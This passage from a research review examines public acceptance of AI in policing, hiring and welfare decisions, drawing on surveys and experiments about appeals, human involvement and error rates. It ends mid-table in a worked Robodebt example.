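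In the university's January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, almost 80% were comfortable with police using facial recognition to find people on watchlists, but only around 55% trusted the police to use it responsibly. So at least a quarter of respondents were comfortable with the tool but did not trust the police to use it responsibly. Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* describes a poll from the following month that also found public support. Few people in the population these surveys cover have ever been wrongly matched.

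Approval also depends on what the police want the technology for. The National Policing Institute asked Americans about automatic licence plate readers, which record passing vehicles and can check them against police lists. It found that 88.3% accepted using them to find missing or abducted children, but only 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. Opinions differed more by age than by race, with younger adults more opposed. Publicity campaigns hardly changed opinions, but commitments to independent audits, recorded reasons for each search and public reporting raised support. Respondents in Schiff and colleagues' study ignored an agency's admission that it wasn't ready, so people may respond more to promised checks than to signs that checks are needed.

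## AI in hiring: what applicants say and what they do

Job applicants who object to an employer's AI can withdraw and apply elsewhere, whereas drivers can't opt out of a traffic camera. This makes hiring a good place to compare what people say about AI with what they do when it affects them.

People mostly say they oppose the use of AI in hiring. TechRadar's *Workers are hitting back at employer plans to use AI* reported in August 2026 that 64% of Britons in a YouGov poll rejected the use of AI to filter job applications. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, about two-thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Yet the share of American human resources professionals whose organisations used AI for such work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Many of the people who told Pew they would stay away have probably applied to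 such employers since, some without knowing it.

### What job seekers choose on paper

In the conjoint experiment by Wang and colleagues, 1,919 American job seekers each made eight choices between two hiring systems. Three-quarters of them said an AI had evaluated them before. In some systems the AI decided alone, and in others a human made the decision. Each system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. A system might also offer an explanation, an opt-out (human evaluation from the start for anyone who wanted it), an appeal (human review after a rejection) or an independent bias audit.

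The table shows how much each change raised the chance that job seekers picked a system.

| Change to the system | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| Appeal | 15.6 |
| Opt-out | 12.9 |
| Explanation | 12.8 |
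| Bias audit | 6.8 |

Taken together, the two arrangements with a human added 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. On these figures, an employer that handed its recruiters' decisions to an AI would have to wrongly reject about 20 fewer of every 100 qualified applicants to stay as attractive as before.

The bias audit, which New York City requires by law, came last. An audit can show whether a system treats groups equally, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant anything they can use.

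The small difference between the first two rows of the table is more troubling. When the AI screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects, whereas a human can correct its mistakes if it only makes suggestions. Yet job seekers preferred the AI that only made suggestions by just 3 points, and the difference did not grow when the system made more mistakes. They seem to have responded to the words "human decides" without considering which applications the human would see. An employer could therefore get nearly all the approval that comes with a human decision-maker while its AI rejected most applicants unseen, which is close to the human-washing concern from the court experiments.

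### Appeals and the error rate

If the error-correction explanation is right, an appeal should be worth more when a system makes more mistakes. Each extra wrongful rejection per hundred qualified applicants reduced job seekers' preference for a system by about 1.4 points in this experiment. As a rough calculation, suppose job seekers assume that appeals correct 55% of wrongful rejections. If a system wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, appeals would reverse 11 rejections per hundred qualified applicants. That would be worth 15.7 points, almost exactly the value that job seekers placed on an appeal.

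If the system wrongly rejected 10%, appeals would rescue 5.5 in every hundred and be worth 7.8 points. At 30%, they would rescue 16.5 and be worth 23.5 points. The value of an appeal should therefore have risen by nearly 16 points between the best systems and the worst, but it rose by 0.1.

This rise was not statistically significant, but a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference or that the study had too few people to find one. Wang and colleagues used an *equivalence test*, which assumes there is a meaningful difference unless the data show otherwise. Before looking at the data, they decided that a change of up to 5 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and that they would call the value of a feature stable only if the whole 90% interval around the estimated change lay inside that range. For the appeal, the interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points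 to a rise of 2.2, so it passed. The opt-out, the audit and the explanation passed too.

The limit of 5 points is a judgement, and someone else might have chosen 3. With that limit, the appeal and the opt-out would still have passed, but the audit and the explanation would have narrowly failed.

Another result suggests that job seekers valued appeals for more than correcting errors. When a system wrongly rejected only 10% of qualified applicants, an appeal was still worth 15.0 points. If the trend between 10% and 30% continued down to zero, eliminating the remaining mistakes would be worth about 14.3 points. An appeal can't reverse more mistakes than the system makes, so it must have offered something else as well. This assumes that the trend continues. Nobody saw an error-free system, and people might value eliminating the last few mistakes more than the rest.

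The error-correction explanation could still be right in a more complicated form. Job seekers may have expected appeals to be useless at an employer that tolerated 30% wrongful rejections, so their lower trust in the appeal cancelled out their greater need for it. They may also have thought that an employer confident enough to offer an appeal had a better system than the stated error rate suggested. Wang and colleagues raise both possibilities and can't exclude either. A simpler possibility is that people choosing between two columns count the good features in each and never work out how one affects another, even though nearly all of these job seekers (92%) noticed that the error rate varied.

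The effect of human involvement did not pass the equivalence test. Human involvement was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% goes against the error-correction explanation, but Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into it because it is not significant under another standard statistical model.

They conclude that the results don't support a simple error-correction account. The results fit the standing explanation and a general distrust of systems accountable to nobody equally well, and this experiment can't separate the two.

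### Seventy thousand applicants in the Philippines

Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied people applying for real jobs in *Voice AI in Firms*. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and a computer randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. About 60% were assigned an interview with an AI voice agent, 20% were assigned one with a human recruiter, and 20% could choose. The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI, and that a human would review the interview and make the decision.

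This natural field experiment was by far the largest test of how people respond to an AI in a process that matters to them. But the AI only asked questions and didn't recommend anyone, so humans had a larger role than in the hybrid decisions in the court experiments.

Of the applicants given an AI interviewer, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those given a recruiter. The AI group was also more likely to start the job and to still be in it a month later. Only 15% of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI to lead to more offers, while 36% had expected fewer. People who got an offer after an AI interview accepted it 92.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% after a human interview, a difference that could be due to chance. In the revised paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

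When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. This doesn't prove that people accept AI in hiring once they encounter it, because there are several other reasons to choose an AI interviewer.

Applicants may have chosen the AI partly for convenience. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they could book an interview faster with the AI. Speed matters because people looking for call-centre work often apply to several recruiters at once. The way the firm offered the choice may also have favoured the AI. Applicants who didn't reply in time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked and then asked whether they wanted an AI or a human interviewer, so choosing a human meant turning down the interviewer already on the line.

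Applicants may also have chosen tactically. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a second paper on the same experiment, by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, in which applicants pick the interviewer they expect to look stronger with. Those who picked the AI had lower scores on the firm's language and analytical tests. An applicant worried about her English might choose the AI because she hopes it will be less strict, whatever she thinks about its fairness.

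Giving applicants a choice of interviewer can also hurt them. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, once employers treat the choice as information about the applicant, weaker applicants end up worse off than if interviewers were assigned at random. Wang and colleagues' job seekers valued an opt-out that appeared to carry no penalty, but they might have valued it less if they had suspected that the employer would hold using it against them.

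### What the applicants thought of the interview

The firm also asked applicants how likely they were to recommend it to a friend, on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave it 8.97 on average after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, which is no real difference. Applicants found the AI about as comfortable to talk to as a recruiter and no more stressful, but less natural.

After an AI interview, 3.30% of applicants said they had experienced gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% after a human interview. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), though both figures are low. Applicants can easily recognise discrimination when a recruiter remarks on their family plans, but they have little to object to when a machine asks everyone the same questions. They would probably not notice if the recruiter who later listened to the recording discriminated.

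These answers come from 2,764 (14%) of the 19,200 people the firm invited to take the survey. People who had hung up on the AI may well have ignored the firm's emails too. Some who replied may have been polite because they hoped for a job.

About 5% of applicants assigned to an AI interviewer ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. Among applicants who could choose, 22% wanted a human. Applicants were assigned to these groups at random, so the groups should be otherwise alike, and most of those who would have preferred a human probably went through with the AI interview when they had no choice. The comparison is rough, because some people who disliked the idea may never have answered the phone. But it suggests that an employer that introduced the AI without offering a choice would have seen only a small part of the objection to it.

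Wang and colleagues' job seekers valued the option of a human from the start at nearly 13 points, yet when real applicants had a similar option, only 22% used it. These results are compatible, because people often like to have an alternative they don't expect to use. The option was also worth less in the Philippines, where a human was going to make the decision anyway.

It is unclear how far the results generalise. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, notes that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. The applicants were mostly in their twenties and positive about AI, and most expected to benefit from it. The firm had no role in the analysis, though Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

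### Talking to a camera

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied a different technology and found a much stronger reaction. In 2024 they advertised three real jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator, and got 3,296 applications. They told every applicant that they had passed the first stage, then varied the next step. A control group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, another group had to book a live Zoom interview, and the rest had to record answers to five questions on an interview platform, with no interviewer present.

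Applicants who had to record their answers also learned whether an AI or the hiring team would evaluate them. The table gives the approximate share of each group that completed the step.

| Next step | Completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link | 85% |
| Live interview | 68% |
| Recorded audio, human evaluates | 44% |
| Recorded audio, AI evaluates | 42% |
| Recorded video, human evaluates | 39% |
| Recorded video, AI evaluates | 36% |

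Overall, 40% completed a recorded interview. Completion was 28 points lower for recorded interviews than for live ones, though the live figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way because only 94 people were in that group. Announcing that an AI would do the evaluating lowered completion by only 3 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The margin of error runs from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 1, so the announcement may have had some effect, but a much smaller one than the recorded format.

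These applicants objected far more to talking to a camera than to having a machine score their answers. The AI interviewer in the Philippines may have done so well because it replied, asked follow-up questions and let applicants ask their own. If people care about being heard, an AI that responds may satisfy them better than a recording that a human will watch later. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this, including the country, the jobs and what each compared the technology with.

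Effort is another reason applicants give up. In a field experiment called *Better Together*, unrelated to the article of the same name on the AI Act, 4,323 applicants were invited to an AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes. Only 1,108 of them, about a quarter, completed it, even though this AI could ask follow-up questions. The experiment had no human interview for comparison, so it is unknown how many would have completed one of the same length with a recruiter.

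### Why applicants gave up

To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues showed 606 Americans with the right skills one of their job advertisements and asked them to imagine being invited to either a live interview or a recorded video interview. Those who imagined a recorded interview rated it less fair (6.64 out of 10, compared with 7.84 for a live interview). They also thought the employer had invited more applicants (35%, compared with 21%), so they expected more competition.

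People rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 8.77 out of 10 if it was live and 8.01 if it was recorded. Avery and colleagues estimate that each extra point of perceived fairness goes with 0.38 points of likelihood. The difference in fairness would therefore account for about 0.46 of the 0.76-point gap, and the difference in expected competition for about 0.15. The estimate for competition has better support because the researchers varied what people were told about it. People told that 75% of applicants had been invited were much less likely to say they would complete the interview than people told that only 3% had. Nobody varied perceived fairness in this way, so, as in the robot court experiments, people who disliked the format for any reason may also have called it unfair.

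This survey's results can be compared with what real applicants did, which is rare. Respondents rated their likelihood of completing a recorded interview at 8 out of 10 on average, but only 40% of real applicants completed one. If only answers of 9 or 10 are counted as a yes, 47% of respondents would have completed a recorded interview and 69% a live one, close to the 40% and 68% of real applicants who did. What people say about applying may therefore be a fair guide to what they do, as long as only near-certain answers count as a yes.

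### Women and the AI's shortlist

Men and women in the control group were equally likely to continue. Among applicants who had to record an interview, women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete it. This gap was not specific to one interview format, and women reacted no worse than men when told that an AI would evaluate them. There was no similar gap between White and Asian applicants, taken together, and Black, Hispanic and other applicants.

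The applicants couldn't see how the evaluators would treat them. Avery and colleagues had both professional recruiters and the platform's AI score every completed interview, whatever the applicants had been told to expect. The AI used only transcripts. The table shows who would have made the shortlist if the employer had taken the top-scoring 10% or 25%.

| | Men | Black, Hispanic and other under-represented applicants |
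|---|---|---|
| Everyone who completed a recorded interview | 59% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top 25% | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| AI's top 25% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Recruiters' top 10% | 62.9% | 30.0% |
| AI's top 10% | 42.2% | 42.0% |

The AI's shortlists had many more women and more applicants from under-represented groups than the recruiters' shortlists. Avery and colleagues rightly present this as a sign that AI can make hiring more diverse. The first row qualifies this a little, because the recruiters' shortlists looked much like the applicant pool and the AI's differed from it.

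The researchers had no performance reviews from the applicants' later employers, so they could not check directly whether the AI was right where it disagreed with the recruiters. They looked instead at LinkedIn profiles a year later. The AI's scores were better than the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or role, but even they explained only about 2% of the variation. The recruiters also tended to let an applicant's first answer influence how they scored the other four, and their scores drifted over the course of the day. The AI was less prone to both problems.

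So the women who withdrew from the recorded interviews would probably have done better in them than with a recruiter, if the AI did the scoring. They had no way of knowing this. An employer could tell them, and it would be worth testing whether that brings them back. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment put little weight on a bias audit, so I wouldn't expect an audit certificate to be enough.

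### After the rejection

Applicants mostly trust AI interviewers, but only until they receive a rejection, according to the Technical University of Munich's July 2026 announcement of a study (Becker, 2026). Most applicants for any job don't get it, and those who haven't heard back yet have less reason to complain.

In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) paid 215 people in Britain, Germany and the United States to take part in a practice interview for an invented customer support job. A lifelike video avatar, male or female and Black or White, interviewed them for about three minutes, asking four questions and responding to the answers. Participants then rated how much they trusted the avatar. Next, the same avatar rejected them in a recorded video, whatever they had said. They rated how fair and how biased the process had been only after this rejection.

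Trust was high before the rejection, at about 5.5 out of 7, but Lau and colleagues did not measure it again afterwards, so they can't show whether it fell. Participants rated the outcome's fairness only after the rejection, and those ratings were lukewarm, between 2.6 and 2.9 out of 5. Everyone got the same rejection, leaving no successful applicants for comparison. There was also no human interviewer, so the study can't show whether rejected applicants turn against an AI more sharply than against a person.

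The study mainly examined the effect of the avatar's appearance. Participants whose race differed from the avatar's were more likely to think that their ethnicity had affected how it treated them (2.19 out of 5, against 1.82 for those who matched). People who shared only the avatar's race or only its gender thought the outcome less fair than people who shared both or neither, by about 0.3 points. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed signals prompt closer scrutiny. The fairness result is only just significant (p = 0.03) and contradicted what they had expected from theories of group identity, so it needs repeating before anyone designs avatars around it.

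One participant was surprised to be rejected because "the interviewer told me my answers were good." Recruiters say encouraging things too, but a language model instructed to be pleasant may say them to everybody. If so, a warm interview could make the rejection feel more arbitrary. HeyGen, which makes the avatars, supported the study.

### Applying despite doubts

Wang and colleagues also asked their job seekers whether an employer that uses AI in hiring has the right to decide this way, which is about as directly as a single question can measure perceived legitimacy. Their answers averaged 2.85 out of 5, just below the midpoint. The same people averaged 3.24 when asked whether they intended to apply to such employers.

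Only 7.8% of Wang and colleagues' sample, about 150 people, clearly doubted that AI hiring was legitimate and still clearly intended to apply. People who thought it more legitimate were generally more willing to apply, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two answers. Because the two questions measure different things, a higher average for intention to apply would not mean that people were applying despite their doubts. Wang and colleagues do not claim that they were.

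Those 150 or so people can consistently object to AI interviews and still take them. In Avery and colleagues' account, applicants go through with an interview if the chance of getting the job times the value of the job, minus the cost of the interview, beats their alternatives. An invented example shows how legitimacy affects this decision. Suppose a job is worth $10,000 more to someone than her next best option, and an interview gives her a 2% chance of getting it. The interview is worth $200 to her. If it costs her $50 in time and she would pay $100 to avoid dealing with a machine, she still takes it. For someone who has been out of work for six months, the job might be worth $30,000 and the interview $600, so she would take it even if her objection were five times as strong.

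On this reasoning, the people with the fewest alternatives can have the strongest objections and still show no sign of them. Avery and colleagues' survey doesn't support this. People who expected plenty of other interviews were no less likely to say they would complete a recorded interview than people who expected few. But the participants were only imagining a job hunt, so their answers had no effect on their income.

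Applying for a job is therefore closer to complying with AI evaluation than to accepting it as legitimate. Steady application numbers show that applicants will tolerate an employer's AI at the wage offered. A drop is no clearer as evidence of whether they see it as legitimate. Most of the people who abandoned Avery and colleagues' recorded interviews would have done so whether a person or an AI was going to evaluate them, so their leaving said little about whether they thought an AI should judge applicants.

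The duty to obey, which is half of perceived legitimacy in research on the police, hardly comes up in hiring, because a rejected applicant has nothing to obey. Applicants who accept a decision as legitimate show it in other ways, such as treating it as settled, applying again or speaking well of the firm. In the Philippines, applicants were as willing to recommend the recruiter to a friend after an AI interview as after a human one. That is better evidence of acceptance than the 78% who chose the AI, because nobody has to recommend an employer to get a job. But it comes from the one in seven who answered the survey, in a process where a human made the final decision.

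## Welfare claimants and AI decisions on benefits

A job applicant who dislikes an employer's AI can apply somewhere else, but someone who needs a welfare benefit can usually apply to only one office. Governments want AI in these offices mainly because it is fast. Services Australia, the country's welfare agency, reported processing 1.3 million unemployment claims in 55 days, which would normally take two and a half years. Speed matters to claimants too, since some can't pay the rent until the decision comes. But agencies often use AI to look for fraud, and its mistakes can lead them to refuse people who are entitled to the money or, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, pursue people for debts they don't owe.

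In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many more wrongful refusals they would accept for a faster decision, and compared claimants' answers with everyone else's.

### A faster AI that refuses more people

The first of their three studies, in February 2022, had 987 American participants, a fifth of whom claimed benefits. Participants read that officials take eight weeks to decide a claim, and that an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more claims. For each of the 36 combinations of speed and error, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely an official) to 100 (definitely the AI).

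The second study, in September 2022, had 1,462 British participants. About half received Universal Credit, a benefit for working-age households on low incomes. This time officials took four weeks, and the AI was up to three weeks faster but wrongly rejected up to 20% more claims. In both studies, about half the participants gave their own view and the rest guessed what the other group would say.

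Dong and colleagues calculated how much accuracy people would give up for speed, based on their views. In the American study, an AI that was a week faster could wrongly reject 2.4 percentage points more claims without becoming less popular. In the British study, the figure was 5 points.

Suppose a British office handles 1,000 valid claims, and an AI saves each claimant a week, or 1,000 weeks of waiting in all. At the British rate of 5 percentage points per week saved, people would consider this gain cancelled out if the AI also wrongly rejected 50 more claimants. One more wrongful rejection therefore counted as much as 20 weeks of waiting spread across other people, or about 42 weeks at the American rate of 2.4 points.

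The exchange rate only compares one AI with another, so it doesn't show that people would replace officials with such an AI. When the AI was as fast and accurate as officials, British participants gave it an average of 45.4, a slight preference for the official. An AI that saves a week but wrongly rejects 5 percentage points more claims should also score about 45, so it would have to be faster or more accurate than that before the average person would choose it.

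British participants seem to have valued each week saved twice as highly as Americans did, possibly because a week was a quarter of the British wait but only an eighth of the American one. In both studies, people accepted about 0.2 points more wrongful rejections for every 1% of the wait that the AI saved. The third study, which expressed speed as a percentage, also produced a rate of 0.2. People may therefore have responded to the share of the wait that the AI removed, even though the rent a claimant owes while waiting depends on the number of weeks.

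The phrase "5% more false rejections" is also ambiguous. In the third study, Dong and colleagues told participants that officials wrongly reject 30% of claims and that 10% more meant 33%. They don't describe giving a starting figure in the first two studies. If participants in those studies read the phrase as 5% more than the officials' error rate, and assumed that rate was 30%, the AI in the example would wrongly reject 15 more people out of 1,000, not 50. One wrongful rejection would then equal about 67 weeks of waiting, so people may dislike errors much more than the headline rates suggest.

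### How far apart claimants and others are

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points out of 100 in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. The gap appeared in all 36 American combinations and all 20 British ones. This consistency is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same people rated every combination, and a group that was slightly less favourable to AI in general would score lower in all of them.

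Claimants are on average more opposed to AI than non-claimants, but the gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one claimant and one non-claimant at random, the claimant would be more opposed only about 56% of the time. By another rough calculation, the gap is about as large as the effect of raising the rate of wrongful rejections by three or four percentage points.

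Neither claimants nor non-claimants favoured the AI when it merely matched officials. The gap between the two groups was never more than 8.7 points in the British study, so non-claimants must also have averaged below 50 for that AI. It would therefore be wrong to say that claimants reject AI and the public accepts it.

The results show that a national average is a poor guide to what claimants want. In a sample like the American one, where a fifth of people claim benefits, the average is about 1 point from the non-claimants' view and nearly 5 points from the claimants'. A system chosen by the average would therefore closely match what non-claimants want.

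The gap among real claimants could also be wider. All the participants came from Prolific, a paid survey website, so they were comfortable online. Amnesty International, a campaigning organisation, reports that the British benefits department's AI and digital systems have caused immense stress to disabled people and people with limited digital skills. The people it describes are unlikely to be on Prolific.

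### Guessing what the other group wants

Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 points in the British one. The British participants had an incentive to guess accurately, as they earned 3p for every guess within 5 points of the other group's average, up to a total of 60p on top of a £1.60 fee.

The table sets claimants' own average at zero and shows how many points above it the other averages were.

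| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Non-claimants' own answers | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 | 4.2 |

Perfect guesses would make the second row match the first and the third row zero. American non-claimants who were asked to imagine applying for a benefit gave almost the same answers as those who gave their own views. British non-claimants moved only 1.5 points towards the claimants' real view, but British claimants guessed nearly all of the difference.

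Dong and colleagues conclude that claimants understand non-claimants better than the reverse. They link this to research suggesting that powerful people struggle to see others' point of view, while marginalised groups have more reason to learn how the majority thinks. The British study supports their conclusion well. The American one supports it less, because claimants there also mostly guessed that others agreed with them. Their error averaged 4.8 points, but only 95 claimants made guesses, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 9.2.

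Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that British non-claimants guessed claimants' views more accurately if they had claimed other benefits before, knew people on Universal Credit or expected to claim soon. An office that wants to know what its claimants think should therefore ask current claimants, since even sympathetic people who know claimants may guess wrong.

### Do claimants mind errors more?

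Only claimants lose money when a claim is wrongly refused, so one might expect them to oppose AI because they worry more about its mistakes. The third study, a conjoint experiment in December 2024, gives some evidence on this. In it, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs. Officials took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30% of claims. The programs were up to 50% faster and made up to 50% more wrongful rejections. The table, from Dong and colleagues, shows how some of these changes affected a program's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, among people giving their own view.

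| Change, compared with officials' performance | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections rise from 30% to 33% | −12 | −11 |
| Wrongful rejections rise from 30% to 45% | −58 | −64 |
| Wait falls from 40 to 36 working days | +1 | +6 |
| Wait falls from 40 to 20 working days | +11 | +19 |

Claimants did not react more strongly to errors than non-claimants did. Overall, they gave errors about 9% less weight and speed about 51% less. A program might halve the wait but raise wrongful rejections from 30% to 33%. Adding up the figures, claimants would be about as likely to choose it as one that performed like the officials (11 points for speed minus 12 for errors), while non-claimants would be 8 points more likely to choose it (19 minus 11).

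More careless answers probably don't explain why claimants put less weight on speed. Carelessness should have shrunk both weights by about the same proportion, but only the weight on speed fell by half.

Surprisingly, people who depend on the money care less about getting it quickly. They may not believe promises of speed, or they may suspect that fast decisions are careless. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants don't recognise. The study can't show what these are, because it described each program only by its speed and errors. It also offered no human alternative, so it shows how claimants choose between AI programs, but not why they prefer an official.

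In the American study, the gap between claimants and non-claimants was widest, at about 13 points, where the AI was only slightly faster and made few extra mistakes. This suggests that fear of errors did not cause the gap. If it had, the gap should have widened as errors increased. The evidence is limited, though, because most people may have rejected an AI that made many mistakes, leaving little room for the groups to differ.

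In interviews described in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), some people who use benefits systems feared that an AI would apply the rules more strictly than a caseworker, and one thought it would be "more likely to deny people". Others hoped that it would be less biased. One participant imagined a chatbot that pointed out which expenses to deduct from income, as a helpful caseworker might. Error rates don't capture these hopes and concerns, because a strict decision can be correct under the rules and still leave out help that a sympathetic official would have offered.

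Claimants may also think better of officials than other people do. In a survey of 5,001 people for the British Department for Work and Pensions (2026), 66% of its customers trusted it to pay benefits accurately, compared with 56% of all participants. Its customers include anyone who has dealt with it in the past year, even employers and people helping a relative, so this is only a loose guide to claimants' views. But if claimants do trust officials more, they have more to lose when an AI replaces those officials. The Black liberals whom the hybrid court only partly reassured may instead trust officials less and have less to lose.

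### Trust, appeals and disclosure

In the British study, participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it replaced officials with each AI. The more they wanted an official to decide, the more trust they expected to lose, with a correlation of 0.77 among claimants and 0.84 among others. Errors were more closely linked to lost trust than slowness was. Dong and colleagues present the link between preference and trust only as a correlation, and participants answered both questions together for each AI, so someone who had just rejected an AI would probably report less trust in a government that used it.

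To test how the use of AI affects trust in government, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, randomly gave 1,198 people in Britain different stories about tax, welfare and bail decisions. Trust averaged 3.21 out of 7 when officials did the work and 3.71 when an AI did routine work and brought clear benefits. But people also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions when the AI did the work.

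Other participants read about the same benefits and one of three risks: the AI's decisions would be hard to challenge, the government would become dependent on it, or its workings were opaque. Trust then fell below the level for officials. The sense of lost control was 4.14 among people who read about officials and between 5.36 and 5.43 among those who read about a risk. Because the figures for the three risks were so similar, people may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general rather than to the lack of an appeal. The story about officials contained no bad news, although a human welfare office can also be opaque and hard to challenge.

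Dong and colleagues told some British participants that claimants could appeal to officials against the AI's decision. These participants believed more strongly than the others that claimants could appeal, but they were not significantly more willing to let the AI decide. Converted roughly to the 100-point scale, the estimated effect was 2 points. The margin of error allows for an effect of more than 4 points, nearly as large as the gap between claimants and non-claimants.

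This result contrasts with the hiring experiment, in which offering an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by nearly 16 percentage points. It also differs from the British survey in Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support 'laws and regulations'*, where 59% said that clear procedures for appealing to a human would make them more comfortable with AI. The job seekers compared systems with and without an appeal, and the survey listed appeals among its answers. Dong and colleagues' participants saw only one version, so nothing prompted them to consider how much an appeal mattered. Many may also have assumed that people can always challenge a welfare decision. If so, telling them they could appeal would do little to reassure them, though learning that they couldn't could still alarm them.

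Involving a human in the original decision may increase perceived legitimacy more than having a human hear the appeal. The Finnish child protection experiment in *Algorithmic governance* concerned automated assessments of what help a family needs. Leaving discretion to a human increased perceived legitimacy, as did disclosing how the algorithm worked. According to *AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier summary of the project, the researchers first ran the experiment with civil servants and then extended it to the public in spring 2024.

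The researchers had expected citizens to value disclosure more than civil servants did, reasoning that the public cares about openness. The published results showed that civil servants valued it more. The citizens were a sample of the whole population, so the experiment can't show whether parents going through such an assessment would value either safeguard more than the general public does.

### A false suspicion of fraud

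Dong and colleagues gave people error rates but no example of a person harmed by an error. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) gave such an example in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, an experiment for RAND, an American research organisation. Their 5,000 American participants read about a state that refused benefits to an eligible unemployed person after flagging the claim as potentially fraudulent. Depending on the version, either officials or an AI looked for signs of fraud. The story resembles what happened in Michigan, where an automated system wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015.

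When the AI flagged the claim, 70% of participants considered the process unfair, compared with 41.5% when the agency's officials did the checking. The same participants had first read about a well-qualified job applicant whom either an AI or human recruiters rejected. In that case, 65% considered the process unfair when the AI made the decision, compared with 23% when the recruiters did.

The first story affected answers to the second. Among people who had already read about an AI rejecting the job applicant, 74% considered the AI's fraud check unfair, compared with 65% of those who had read about human recruiters. The gap between AI and officials is still about 25 points among people who first read about recruiters. The wording may account for some of this gap, because one version attributed the flag to "the AI algorithm" and the other to the agency's "application review process", and a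 process is harder to blame than a machine or a named official.

This gap looks far larger than the slight preference for officials in the British study. One reason may be that Treyger and colleagues gave no error rates, so participants had to guess how often each method goes wrong. After reading about the fraud check, 72% agreed that the AI's process might lead to too many incorrect decisions, compared with 56% for officials. Participants also thought the AI was less transparent, but not significantly more biased. The preference for humans is much smaller when people know how the two perform, as in the experiments that showed people each decision-maker's record.

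Treyger and colleagues also asked people what they would do if this happened to them. Among those who considered the process unfair, 87% of those who read about the AI said they would probably file a complaint or appeal, compared with 80% of those who read about officials. Many more people also considered the AI's process unfair. Combining the share who considered the process unfair with the share of them who would complain or appeal gives about 61% of everyone who read about the AI, compared with 33% of those who read about officials.

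If real claimants behaved this way, a welfare office that switched to AI and made the same mistakes could face nearly twice as many challenges. But people often do less than they say they will, as in the recorded job interviews, and a claimant may not want to draw more attention to a claim the office already suspects.

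## Benefit systems that lost public acceptance: Australia and the Netherlands

In RAND's survey, most people who thought a fraud check was unfair said they would complain or appeal. Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government unlawfully billed about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients and collected money from about 381,000 of them. Some paid when asked, while in other cases the government took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

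Robodebt applied a fixed rule and used no machine learning. The Dutch tax office used a self-learning algorithm, but to help choose whom to investigate, so neither affair is simply a case of an AI getting decisions wrong.

### How Robodebt produced a debt

Australians on income support reported their earnings each fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, which reduced that fortnight's payment if they had earned more than a set amount. Employers separately reported each worker's annual pay to the tax office.

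Robodebt compared the two records, and if they didn't match, recipients had to go online and explain why. If they didn't reply, gave an explanation the system didn't accept, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had named, which was often the whole year. It then treated the average as the person's real earnings in each fortnight and claimed back any benefit that someone with those earnings shouldn't have received. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to give evidence, described this process in its 2023 report, and barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces extracts.

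In an example with invented figures, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, correctly reports that she earned nothing, and receives $6,500 in total. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year.

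| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $0 | $2,000 |
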